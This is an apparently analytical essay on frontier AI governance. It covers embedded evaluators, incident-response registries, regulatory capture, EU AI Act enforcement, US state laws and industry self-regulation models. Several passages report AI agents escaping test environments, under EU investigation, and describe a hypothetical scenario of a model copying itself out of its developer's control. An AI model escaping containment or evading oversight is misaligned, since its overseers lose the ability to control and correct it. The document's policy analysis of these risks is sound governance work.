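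In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The projects are short, evaluators can talk to only some of the staff, and no evaluator is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the Accord asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator, not for an employee's level of access.

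Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

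Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners work for the regulator, so a bank cannot choose a more lenient one or end the inspection. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and set the terms.

### Planning for when prevention fails

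Testing and embedded evaluation are mostly meant to prevent accidents. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers have neglected to plan how they and governments would respond together to a serious one. The reason is another collective action problem, in which everyone benefits if a developer keeps emergency staff ready or agrees in advance to restrict a product, but that developer bears most of the cost.

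Other fields have standing arrangements for emergencies. In the United States, a designated agency for each critical sector brings owners and operators together through permanent channels. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain health threats within a set time. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides a common vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, which helps avoid disputes about terms during a crisis. Mengesha thinks AI needs similar arrangements before a disaster, because there may be too little time to learn during one.

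The proposed Scenario Response Registry would be run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would cause them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would then compare the plans and look for gaps.

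Suppose a cloud provider plans to shut down the escaped model as soon as a government agency asks it to, while the agency plans to ask as soon as the provider confirms where the model is running. If the provider will not search its customers' accounts without a request, nothing happens. Each plan looks sensible alone, and the flaw appears only when someone reads them together. (The example is invented.)

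Participants would disclose what they would do if a disaster occurred, without having to agree on how likely one is. To discourage empty promises, Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. Participants could also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act. The authority would be a partner as long as filing was voluntary, but would be mandating if the law punished companies for not filing.

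Mengesha relies partly on experiments based on climate change, in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay. A registry would show developers how others intended to respond but not where the danger begins, so the experiments support Mengesha's account of the problem better than they support the proposed registry. Mengesha acknowledges that companies might also resist, because a published trigger limits their freedom and a badly chosen one causes false alarms. Developers would need antitrust advice before showing rivals their plans to halt training.

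Security specialists have also called for permanent channels between government and developers. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. They argue that AI developers face attacks from hostile states and that no company can handle these attacks alone. Governments could share classified intelligence about threats, help vet staff with access to sensitive systems, and pay for security measures that no single company could justify commercially.

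The participants ranked sharing threat and incident information second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Joint public-private investment in security ranked sixth for importance. Incident response frameworks ranked third for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance, so participants seem to have seen them as a cheap improvement. These rankings are expert opinion, not measured results. Three of the paper's 12 authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to developers and governments and could profit from several of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

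### Capture and dependence on goodwill

Capture means that a public body comes to serve the industry it deals with instead of the public. An institute is vulnerable because it needs developers' permission to do its work, and officials who want access to a developer's next model have a reason to criticize its previous one less harshly. Araujo and colleagues report concerns that close ties to industry could affect the institutes' impartiality. *Safer together*, a 2024 article on the institutes' international network, warns of industry capture and recommends including civil society groups.

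AISI's report on Mythos 5 is evidence against capture, since it embarrassed Anthropic, whose cooperation AISI needed. But within weeks, AISI lost early access to the next Mythos model. Anthropic had not explained why, and the two events may be unrelated. Officials at other institutes could still conclude that criticizing developers is risky.

An institute without regulatory powers cannot license a developer that doesn't deserve it, which limits the damage from capture, but it can still give false reassurance. The best protection is to agree on publication rules before anyone knows the results. METR's terms with Anthropic are a useful model, and an institute could ask for the same rights to publish without a developer veto and to challenge redactions in public.

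Using private evaluators does not remove the problem. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the $1 billion associated with the Accenture deal as what each company expects to invest in AI safety, not as a fee from Anthropic. It also cites an open letter in which evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts free access to models.

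Public funding gives public institutes an advantage, but developers can still refuse to deal with them. By 25 September, reports suggested that both OpenAI and Anthropic would withhold new models from AISI. This was Anthropic's second such refusal within a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Weeks earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

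Relations between governments may have contributed to the refusal. In June the United States temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American companies. But AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even when Anthropic otherwise limited it to selected American organisations, so restricted access alone does not explain the later refusal.

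Testing a model after release would be a poor substitute for testing it before, because AISI would miss the period when the developer can most easily change the safeguards. Even after release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to selected American organisations. Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, uses the same underlying model but blocks some of the work AISI would most want to examine.

Developers do have reasons to cooperate. Anthropic values the institutes' knowledge of hacking, intelligence analysis and threats, which few private evaluators can match. A developer preparing to sell a model with advanced hacking abilities may want that help more than it fears the findings. A developer has less incentive to cooperate when the institutes are likely to find that its own agents misbehave.

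Institutes could also recognise each other's tests, as *Safer together* suggests. This would save duplicated work and let Britain rely on an American evaluation when it had no access of its own. But Britain would then depend on the American government instead of American companies, and *Safer together* warns that political tensions could end cooperation between institutes.

### Does partnership weaken the case for law?

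Both institute testing and public pledges may persuade legislators that the problem is already under control. CNBC quotes Trump praising AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

But experience with powerful models has also led at least one partner to ask for more legislation. In June 2026, five months before he set out his principles for legislation, Amodei argued that the transparency laws Anthropic had supported were no longer enough, citing the disruption that an early version of Mythos had caused in cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he already wanted compulsory outside tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research that could increase those risks, and he compared these tests to the inspections that aircraft must pass.

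Partnership also gives officials experience they would need to run compulsory testing. A regulator that has never examined a frontier model would struggle to write a sensible test or to recognise when a developer had cheated on one. Legislators may use that experience or treat the voluntary arrangement as sufficient, depending largely on what they learn about it. If an institute publishes each refusal of access as well as its completed tests, legislators can see how much of the industry the voluntary system misses.

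## What does it mean to mandate coordination?

A law can bind a developer that refuses to sign a pledge or to let an institute test its models. But most safety laws impose the same duty on each developer separately rather than requiring developers to coordinate with one another. The result can still resemble an agreement, because every developer takes the precaution and none falls behind its rivals by doing so. Developers also don't have to negotiate with competitors, which removes most of the antitrust problem.

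### Four things a law can compel

A law can compel developers to join a scheme, behave in a certain way, disclose information or submit to an outside audit.

| What the law compels | Example | What developers can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | US brokerage firms must join FINRA, an industry-funded regulator | The rules, collectively, if government approves them |
| Conduct | Under EU law, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks | The method, unless the law prescribes one |
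| Disclosure | Large developers in California must publish a safety framework | Most of the content |
| Outside audit | OpenAI has proposed a compulsory annual audit | A lot if the auditor applies the developer's own framework, little if it applies a public standard |

A disclosure mandate usually leaves developers the most freedom, because a developer with a weak safety plan can comply by publishing it honestly. In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that state laws requiring safety frameworks do not guarantee that the frameworks are adequate.

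ARI also distinguishes compliance audits, which check whether a developer follows its own framework, from adequacy audits, which check whether the framework meets a minimum standard. Suppose a developer promises to test once a year whether its models can help with biological weapons, but releases a new model every two months. It would pass a compliance audit even if it released five of that year's six models untested.

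Only compulsory membership forces rival developers to work together. Members have a say in the rules, but a developer that loses a vote still has to obey them.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act compels conduct and disclosure. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Developers of these models have four main duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces:

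- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable, but the Code of Practice fills in much of this detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Drafting began in October 2024, and the final version appeared on 10 July 2025 after three published drafts. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that developers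 could use the code to demonstrate compliance.

The Code is a form of co-regulation, though developers only advised on the text. Article 55 lets them rely on the Code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. They may then gain more influence, because private bodies made up mostly of industry participants write the technical standards, according to *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

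The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* is voluntary, and it promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. For signatories, the Commission focuses on checking that they follow the Code. The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce that helps them apply it consistently. The EU therefore helps run the Code and also enforces the law behind it.

A developer that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but must show the European Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". The Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that the developer compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. The developer may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing is voluntary, but this extra work makes it the easier option for most developers. A developer should sign unless the benefits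 of going its own way outweigh the extra work.

Twenty-six companies signed the Code at first, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). Anthropic is also on the Commission's list of signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, although it joined the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the 2026 Accord. Perhaps companies sign more readily when no regulator will check on them, but Meta may have objected to the Code's contents.

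### European enforcement so far

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported. It can increase the pressure in stages:

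1. The AI Office requests documents and other information.
2. If the answers are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself.
3. It may then open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.
4. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines are a separate sanction. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers in the first stage can already face one.

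The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

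On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from test environments, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report does not help much with incidents the developer has not noticed.

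On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings to follow in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, notes that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

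*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Article 55 includes risks from a model's development, which suggests that testing counts. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research or development before putting them on the market. A developer whose agents ran on an unreleased model could rely on that exclusion, though the argument would be much weaker if the model was already on sale. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

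The answer also matters for the pacing proposals, because a company may use its most capable model to build the next one months before releasing either. A law that applies only after release would not cover that period.

### What American states compel

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, mainly compels disclosure. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European threshold, and its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

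A large developer can also be fined under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, which gives the promises in it some legal force. But the developer can change those promises as long as it publishes the new version with an explanation. The law therefore does not stop a company from dropping a commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause.

The difference in penalties is large. A company with an annual turnover of 20 billion could face an EU fine of up to 600 million. If a precaution costs it 30 million, a 5% chance of that fine is enough to make the precaution worthwhile. A penalty of 1 million would not be enough even if detection were certain, unless the state could prove 30 separate violations. (The turnover and cost are invented, and the calculation ignores reputation.)

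New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI says the act shares core requirements with SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315. ARI counts three states that have enacted laws on safety frameworks, presumably these three. But Khan warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposals, that the state laws, the EU Code and the voluntary commitments do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A developer could therefore face similar duties in several places and still have to write a separate report for each.

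Two other California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, cover those who evaluate and audit AI developers. They appear to be the two bills on evaluation and auditing that the governor signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813, as Thomas described it in April, when it was still a bill, would have a state commission set standards and license independent verification organisations. Developers that passed verification could gain protection from some lawsuits, but none would have to apply. In that form, SB 813 would count as facilitating under the four-question test. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, so it would impose a mandate on auditors but not on developers.

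Federal law could override all of these. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the states' common requirements nationally and then bar the states from regulating the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could cancel state laws in a single sentence, but the federal tests and auditors that should replace them might take years to develop, leaving developers less regulated in the meantime. ARI's version avoids this gap because complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. Congress had passed no new law on frontier AI by the end of November 2026.

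### Proposals for supervised self-regulation

Developers know their systems better than officials do, but they benefit from lenient rules. Several proposals try to use their knowledge without letting them make the final decisions.

**A FINRA for AI.** The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Their fees fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules. Thomas proposes that Congress create a federal agency for AI, similar to the SEC, and require every developer above certain thresholds to join an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum would become that body, and each member would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors.

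If a model scored above the danger threshold on a test of biological risk, the body could demand further tests, require better safeguards or block the release. It could fine a developer that went ahead anyway and suspend the model. Small rule changes, such as an updated test, would take effect at once, although the agency could suspend them. Larger changes would go through public comment and government approval within months. The agency would have the final say on rules and enforcement.

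Because membership would be compulsory and the law would authorise the cooperation, rivals could set common standards without antitrust liability. But self-regulation has not always prevented collusion in finance. In the 1994 "odd-eighths" scandal, dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange kept their margins wide by not quoting certain prices. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse boards. An AI body with perhaps a dozen members would be more concentrated than FINRA. If each of 12 members had one seat, the board would need at least 13 independent members to have an independent majority. Thomas argues that a dozen companies would also be easier to supervise than thousands.

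In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) prefers several competing private certifiers to one regulator. The certifiers would write standards and check compliance, and government would authorise and oversee them. A developer that chose to join one and met its standards would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for harm) over customers' misuse of its models.

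Ball argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competition would show which approach works best. But developers might choose the most lenient body. Ball includes safeguards, and Thomas describes one in a similar model, under which every member loses its protection if government withdraws the body's authorisation. That gives members a reason to monitor each other, but Thomas points out that the pressure is weak in a body with few members.

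Ball's scheme also counts as facilitating under the four-question test, because a developer can refuse without a penalty. Whether developers join depends on how much they fear lawsuits. A developer joins if certification costs 7 and removes expected legal costs of 8, but stays out if those legal costs are only 2 because courts rarely hold developers responsible for misuse.

**Compulsory insurance.** Liability does little to restrain a company that could not pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $500 million a year. If the law required it to buy $200 billion of cover, an accurate premium would be at least $2 billion a year, and the developer would have a much stronger reason to reduce the risk.

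*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recommends that government require AI developers to carry insurance, but only for catastrophic risks. A specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders), would cover a few major developers. The law would forbid pure captives, which insure only their parent company, because a developer using one would in effect be insuring itself. The insurer would write safety conditions into its policies, monitor developers and adjust premiums. Government would decide what counted as adequate insurance.

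Insurance can also make companies more careless, since someone else pays for the damage, and insurers have sometimes cut prices to win customers without demanding better safety. A single specialised insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but it might struggle to price a disaster that has never happened or to find enough money to cover it. Thomas notes that private nuclear insurers in the United States offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single commercial aircraft. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and could benefit from an insurance requirement, although the company did not fund the research.

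**RAND's three compliance models.** Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, focus on protecting models from theft, misuse and tampering. They studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, interviewed experts, and designed three options for AI:

- Government writes security standards for all high-risk developers, inspects them and can suspend their operations.
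- Government authorises developers to sell to federal agencies if they meet its standards, with third parties doing the audits.
- An industry consortium writes the standards, certifies members and can remove a certificate.

They rate the first option high for security and compliance but expect it to burden companies the most. They rate the consortium medium-low on both, with a much lighter burden, and purely voluntary collaboration lower still. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound. A consortium that set very demanding standards would lose members, because any developer could leave. Government purchasing falls in between, since a developer that does not want federal customers can ignore its conditions.

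ARI's blueprint would let industry advise on the rules but not write them. The rules would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each developer would write its own safety framework, but government would set minimum standards for it and could not later lower the level of protection. Developers would also report quarterly on how far they had automated their own research, and report any major change within four business days.

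Government examiners would do all the checking at first. If enough capable private verifiers emerged, they could take over part of the work, with fees passing through a fund controlled by the regulator. Government would still decide whether each framework was adequate and impose every penalty. Passing an examination would not protect developers from lawsuits. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

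The proposals differ most in where they put the power to say no:

| Proposal | Who writes the detailed rules | Who enforces them | What government can veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's FINRA for AI | Industry body with independent directors | Industry body, with an agency above it | Any rule or penalty |
| Ball's certification | Competing private bodies | The same bodies | A body's authority to certify |
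| Trout's insurance requirement | Insurer | Insurer, with government requiring cover | Inadequate insurance |
| RAND's government standards | Government | Government | Operation of an unsafe developer |
| RAND's federal authorisation | Government | Government, using outside auditors | Sales to federal agencies |
| RAND's industry certification | Industry consortium | The consortium | Nothing |
| ARI's blueprint | Government sets minimum standards, developers write frameworks | Government | Inadequate frameworks and, in an emergency, development or release |

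### A mandate is only as strong as the agency behind it

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal would require developers to have CAISI test their most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff or computing power, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI could keep up with their releases. Suppose CAISI can test 12 models a year and developers release 20, so eight go out without a completed test. If releases rise to 40 and CAISI does not grow, 28 go out that way, and the share tested falls from 60% to 30% under the same law. Developers would not have to plan this, because a burst of competing releases would overload CAISI just when they had the most reason to rush.

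A law with penalties also weakens when inspectors examine a smaller share of models. If that share halves, the chance of detecting a violation halves too, and the penalty has to double to deter developers as much.

Khan suggests that Congress could give CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, in place of automatic permission. That would give CAISI time to finish, but its delays would burden developers, and an underfunded agency could hold up safe models as well as dangerous ones. A draft House bill implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year. At that level, Khan thinks hiring experts, whom AI companies pay far more, and building secure facilities for classified work are bigger problems than computing. Recruiting from the companies would help, but would require rules to stop evaluators from favouring past or future employers.

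Very few people are qualified to audit a frontier developer, so private auditors would not easily solve the shortage. Because the United States has only about five such developers, Khan thinks government might test them faster and more independently than a new private market would. ARI plans to begin with government examiners for similar reasons. It leaves room for private verifiers later because the number of models, internal uses and risks could eventually become too much for any government team to handle.

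An agency also needs definitions it can enforce. Khan points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting major cyber incidents, and four years later the incidents that companies must report still had no settled definition. OpenAI's proposal relies on terms such as "severe risk" without defining them. Two of its main concerns, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, have no agreed measures. CAISI would have to develop them with help from the developers it would test.

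### Arguments for and against moving to law

The best argument for law is that it binds developers that would refuse a pledge or abandon one when a rival gets close. Compensation after a catastrophe cannot replace a rule made in advance, because the harm may be irreversible and the company may be unable to pay.

Law can also restrain officials. ARI claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". ARI is an advocacy group arguing for a statute, and it doesn't give examples in its blueprint. But if the claim is right, a statute could replace informal pressure with a published standard and a way to appeal.

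The main argument against moving quickly is that nobody yet knows how to write some of the rules. Without a reliable test of whether a developer can keep control of a model, officials would have to accept weak evidence or block everything.

Rules can also go out of date. Ball notes that many thresholds written for earlier systems did not cover models trained to reason through problems, even though these were clearly at the frontier. He would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models. Thomas would let an industry body update technical rules quickly. Both ideas would help regulation keep up with the technology, but they also give more discretion to someone other than the legislature, so the quality of the supervisor matters more.

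The effect on competition is less clear. Khan warns that tests and audits could impose a cost on any start-up that reaches the frontier. Thomas replies that compliance costs are small beside the billions of dollars it takes to train a frontier model. This argument is persuasive for companies already spending billions, but a fixed computing threshold could cover smaller developers as computing gets cheaper. ARI's spending requirement and its regular review of the threshold would reduce that risk.

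These objections apply less to some duties than to others. Incident reporting, published frameworks and whistleblower protection already have models in existing law, and an agency can start with them before it knows how to test for loss of control. These duties would not stop a dangerous release, though. For that, ARI proposes an emergency order that could halt development or use at once but would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Officials might be able to provide it if a model were stolen or there were a clear plan to attack a power grid. But if a model only seemed likely to escape human control, they would again lack reliable tests and might have to let the order lapse.

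## Does it matter whether a government starts a scheme or helps to run it?

A government can do a lot at one stage of a scheme and very little at another. Inception is the stage in which people propose, design and launch a scheme, and implementation is the stage in which they run, monitor, enforce and revise it. In 2023 the White House helped to launch a set of commitments and then left companies to keep them. Companies wrote the first frontier safety frameworks, but California can now fine large developers that break theirs.

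### What each phase involves

Each phase has four main tasks. The examples below are for a programme in which developers test each other's models.

| Phase | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Raising the problem | Showing that developers miss dangers in their own models |
| Inception | Convening | Getting rivals to meet |
| Inception | Drafting | Deciding which tests to run and who sees the results |
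| Inception | Seed money | Paying for the first staff and computing |
| Implementation | Operating | Running the tests |
| Implementation | Monitoring | Checking that developers submit every model they promised |
| Implementation | Enforcing | Suspending a developer that holds one back |
| Implementation | Revising | Replacing a test that every model now passes |

The collective action model suggests that help with the launch is not enough if developers need continuing support. In its basic version, each of the five developers needs an extra 7 every year to make a safety measure worthwhile. If a government pays slightly more than 70% of the cost for only one year, all five join and then leave.

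The result is different if complying hurts a developer mainly by letting rivals get ahead. Once everyone has joined, no developer wants to leave, so the scheme can survive after the government withdraws. But developers stay only while they are confident that the others are complying, so somebody has to keep checking. That could be a government, an industry body or a private auditor, as long as developers trust the results.

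### Four combinations

Suppose a government counts as highly involved in a phase if it does at least two of the four tasks, alone or with companies. This gives four combinations.

| | Low involvement in implementation | High involvement in implementation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low involvement at inception** | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations; Frontier Model Forum | South Africa's corporate governance code; safety frameworks under California's SB 53 |
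| **High involvement at inception** | Sector information-sharing centres; White House commitments of 2023 | Commercial Aviation Safety Team; US AI Safety Institute Consortium; EU Code of Practice |

The rule is crude because it counts an afternoon of convening the same as years of it, but it makes each placement easy to check. The White House convened the companies in 2023 and edited the text, but it did none of the four implementation tasks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's launch statement, its founders planned to set up the charter, governance and funding themselves and consult governments afterwards.

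The 2026 Accord is harder to place. Companies had raised the problem before the president convened them, and officials have since agreed deadlines with them. If officials also start checking whether companies meet the deadlines, the Accord will belong in the right-hand column.

### Nuclear power: inspectors that the industry hired

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best-known case of an industry regulating itself. Accounts of its origin differ. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits a panel that President Carter set up after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. An early account published by the National Academies credits a committee of the nuclear industry's own association, which wanted a long-term solution to problems in plant operations. Both could be right if the industry had the idea and the president's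 panel then backed it. No law created INPO, and a committee of industry appointees guided it.

INPO evaluates every American nuclear plant once every two years. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the process:

1. A team of INPO staff and experienced people from other plants spends two weeks watching how the site works and reviewing its data.
2. The team writes a report on the plant's strengths and on what it should improve.
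3. The plant's managers reply in writing, explaining what they will do about the problems.

INPO cannot fine anyone, so it relies partly on peer pressure at a yearly conference to get its advice followed. Managers can more easily dismiss an official who has never run a reactor than a team drawn from other plants.

The other part is insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, which governs nuclear liability, operators share the cost of an accident that exceeds the insurance of the plant where it happened. If 50 operators split an excess of $5 billion equally, to use invented numbers, each pays $100 million for a mistake at somebody else's plant, so each has good reason to want that plant inspected. The blogger Devanney argues that operators founded INPO when they belatedly realised this, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He is scathing about the federal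 regulator's inspectors, so his comparison of them with INPO is not neutral, but the insurance link explains why a "voluntary" body has so much power over its members.

An insurer always knows whether a plant belongs to INPO, so in the model the chance of detecting an outsider, *q*, is 1, and an extra premium of 7 would close the gap. Insurance gives INPO much of the effect of a mandate, and the law behind this arrangement concerns who pays for accidents.

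The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, was also present throughout. In the years after the accident, people argued about how to divide the work. The American Nuclear Society's *Looking back at coverage of TMI* contrasts two articles from the period. In one, Nunzio Palladino examined how the NRC and INPO could both make stringent demands on the industry. In the other, Clark, arguing from the utilities' side, wrote that the NRC "should not try to manage our business", though he also told the industry not to oppose new requirements without sound reasons.

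INPO's contribution is hard to separate from the regulator's, because the government was tightening its rules at the same time and no group of plants had only INPO or only the stricter rules. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* studies the new federal regulations of 1979 to 1985 and credits the NRC's reforms with helping to make the industry relatively safe.

The oil industry considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. Bill Reilly, co-chair of the presidential commission on the spill, said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, later launched a Center for Offshore Safety, which uses outside auditors to assess companies' safety programmes. A trade association also has to defend its members, so its safety centre starts with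 a conflict of interest that INPO was better placed to avoid.

### Aviation: government and industry together

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team brings the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) together with airlines, manufacturers and unions. Its members look for common causes in accident data, agree on remedies such as new training or cockpit equipment, and check whether airlines adopt them. The FAA could order many of these remedies, but it learns more by working with the companies, and the companies help decide which remedies come first.

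The team depends on an unusual amount of evidence. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) lists what aircraft record, including thrust, fuel, cabin pressure and some of the pilots' actions. Airlines must also have voluntary reporting systems that do not punish staff who report a hazard. A separate national system takes confidential reports, and its database and bulletins are open to every pilot, according to a pilot's commentary in CircleID on a proposed AI equivalent. So a crew can learn from a near miss at a rival airline without knowing which one it was.

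The team is usually said to have aimed to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80% by 2007 and to have slightly exceeded that target, though the result is unverified. Even if the risk fell that much, the team may not have caused all of it, because new aircraft and regulations were arriving in the same years and flying had been getting safer for decades. Gizmodo now puts the risk of dying on an airline flight at less than 1 in 98 million, but that figure reflects the safety of aviation as a whole and is much weaker evidence about any one programme.

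Fatal accidents are also too rare for a few good years to prove much. A country that averages one a year has about a 37% chance of a year with none and a 14% chance of two such years in a row, even if the risk hasn't changed. The team's other data matter so much because near misses and equipment warnings are common enough to show a trend before anyone dies.

### Information-sharing centres: government asks, industry runs

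In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, such as banking and power networks. It encouraged companies to create a centre for sharing information about threats and left the design largely to them. They instead created separate centres for different sectors, beginning with finance in 1999, and companies in each sector generally run their own.

A bank that discovers a new attack can send the technical details to the financial centre, which can remove the bank's name and warn the others. Attackers who succeed against one bank often try the same method on the next, so every member benefits from a quick warning and loses little by sending one. This is close to the version of the model in which a launch is enough. The government's request settled who should go first, and members then had their own reasons to continue.

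The centres have survived several changes of president, but that doesn't show how many attacks they prevented. They also only share information. In a policy brief, the Frontier Model Forum separates information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, and warns that a mechanism built for one may suit the others poorly. A centre that passes warnings between banks doesn't tell a regulator what went wrong or decide who shuts down which system in an emergency.

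The Forum's information-sharing agreement of March 2025 is the nearest AI equivalent, although the developers started it without a government directive. It also covers capabilities of concern, and sharing information about these reveals more about a developer than reporting a phishing email reveals about a bank.

### The rise and partial return of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

The US government took the main role in both starting and running the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In November 2023 NIST, the federal standards agency, invited organisations to apply within 75 days, and more than 600 did. According to NIST, Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, announced the consortium on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members. NIST housed the consortium and promised that its work would be "open and transparent". The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own scheme, also joined.

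The consortium's members, including all 16 companies that made the White House commitments, signed cooperative research agreements with NIST. The consortium existed to develop guidelines and measurement methods, so it never had the power to inspect a developer or delay a model.

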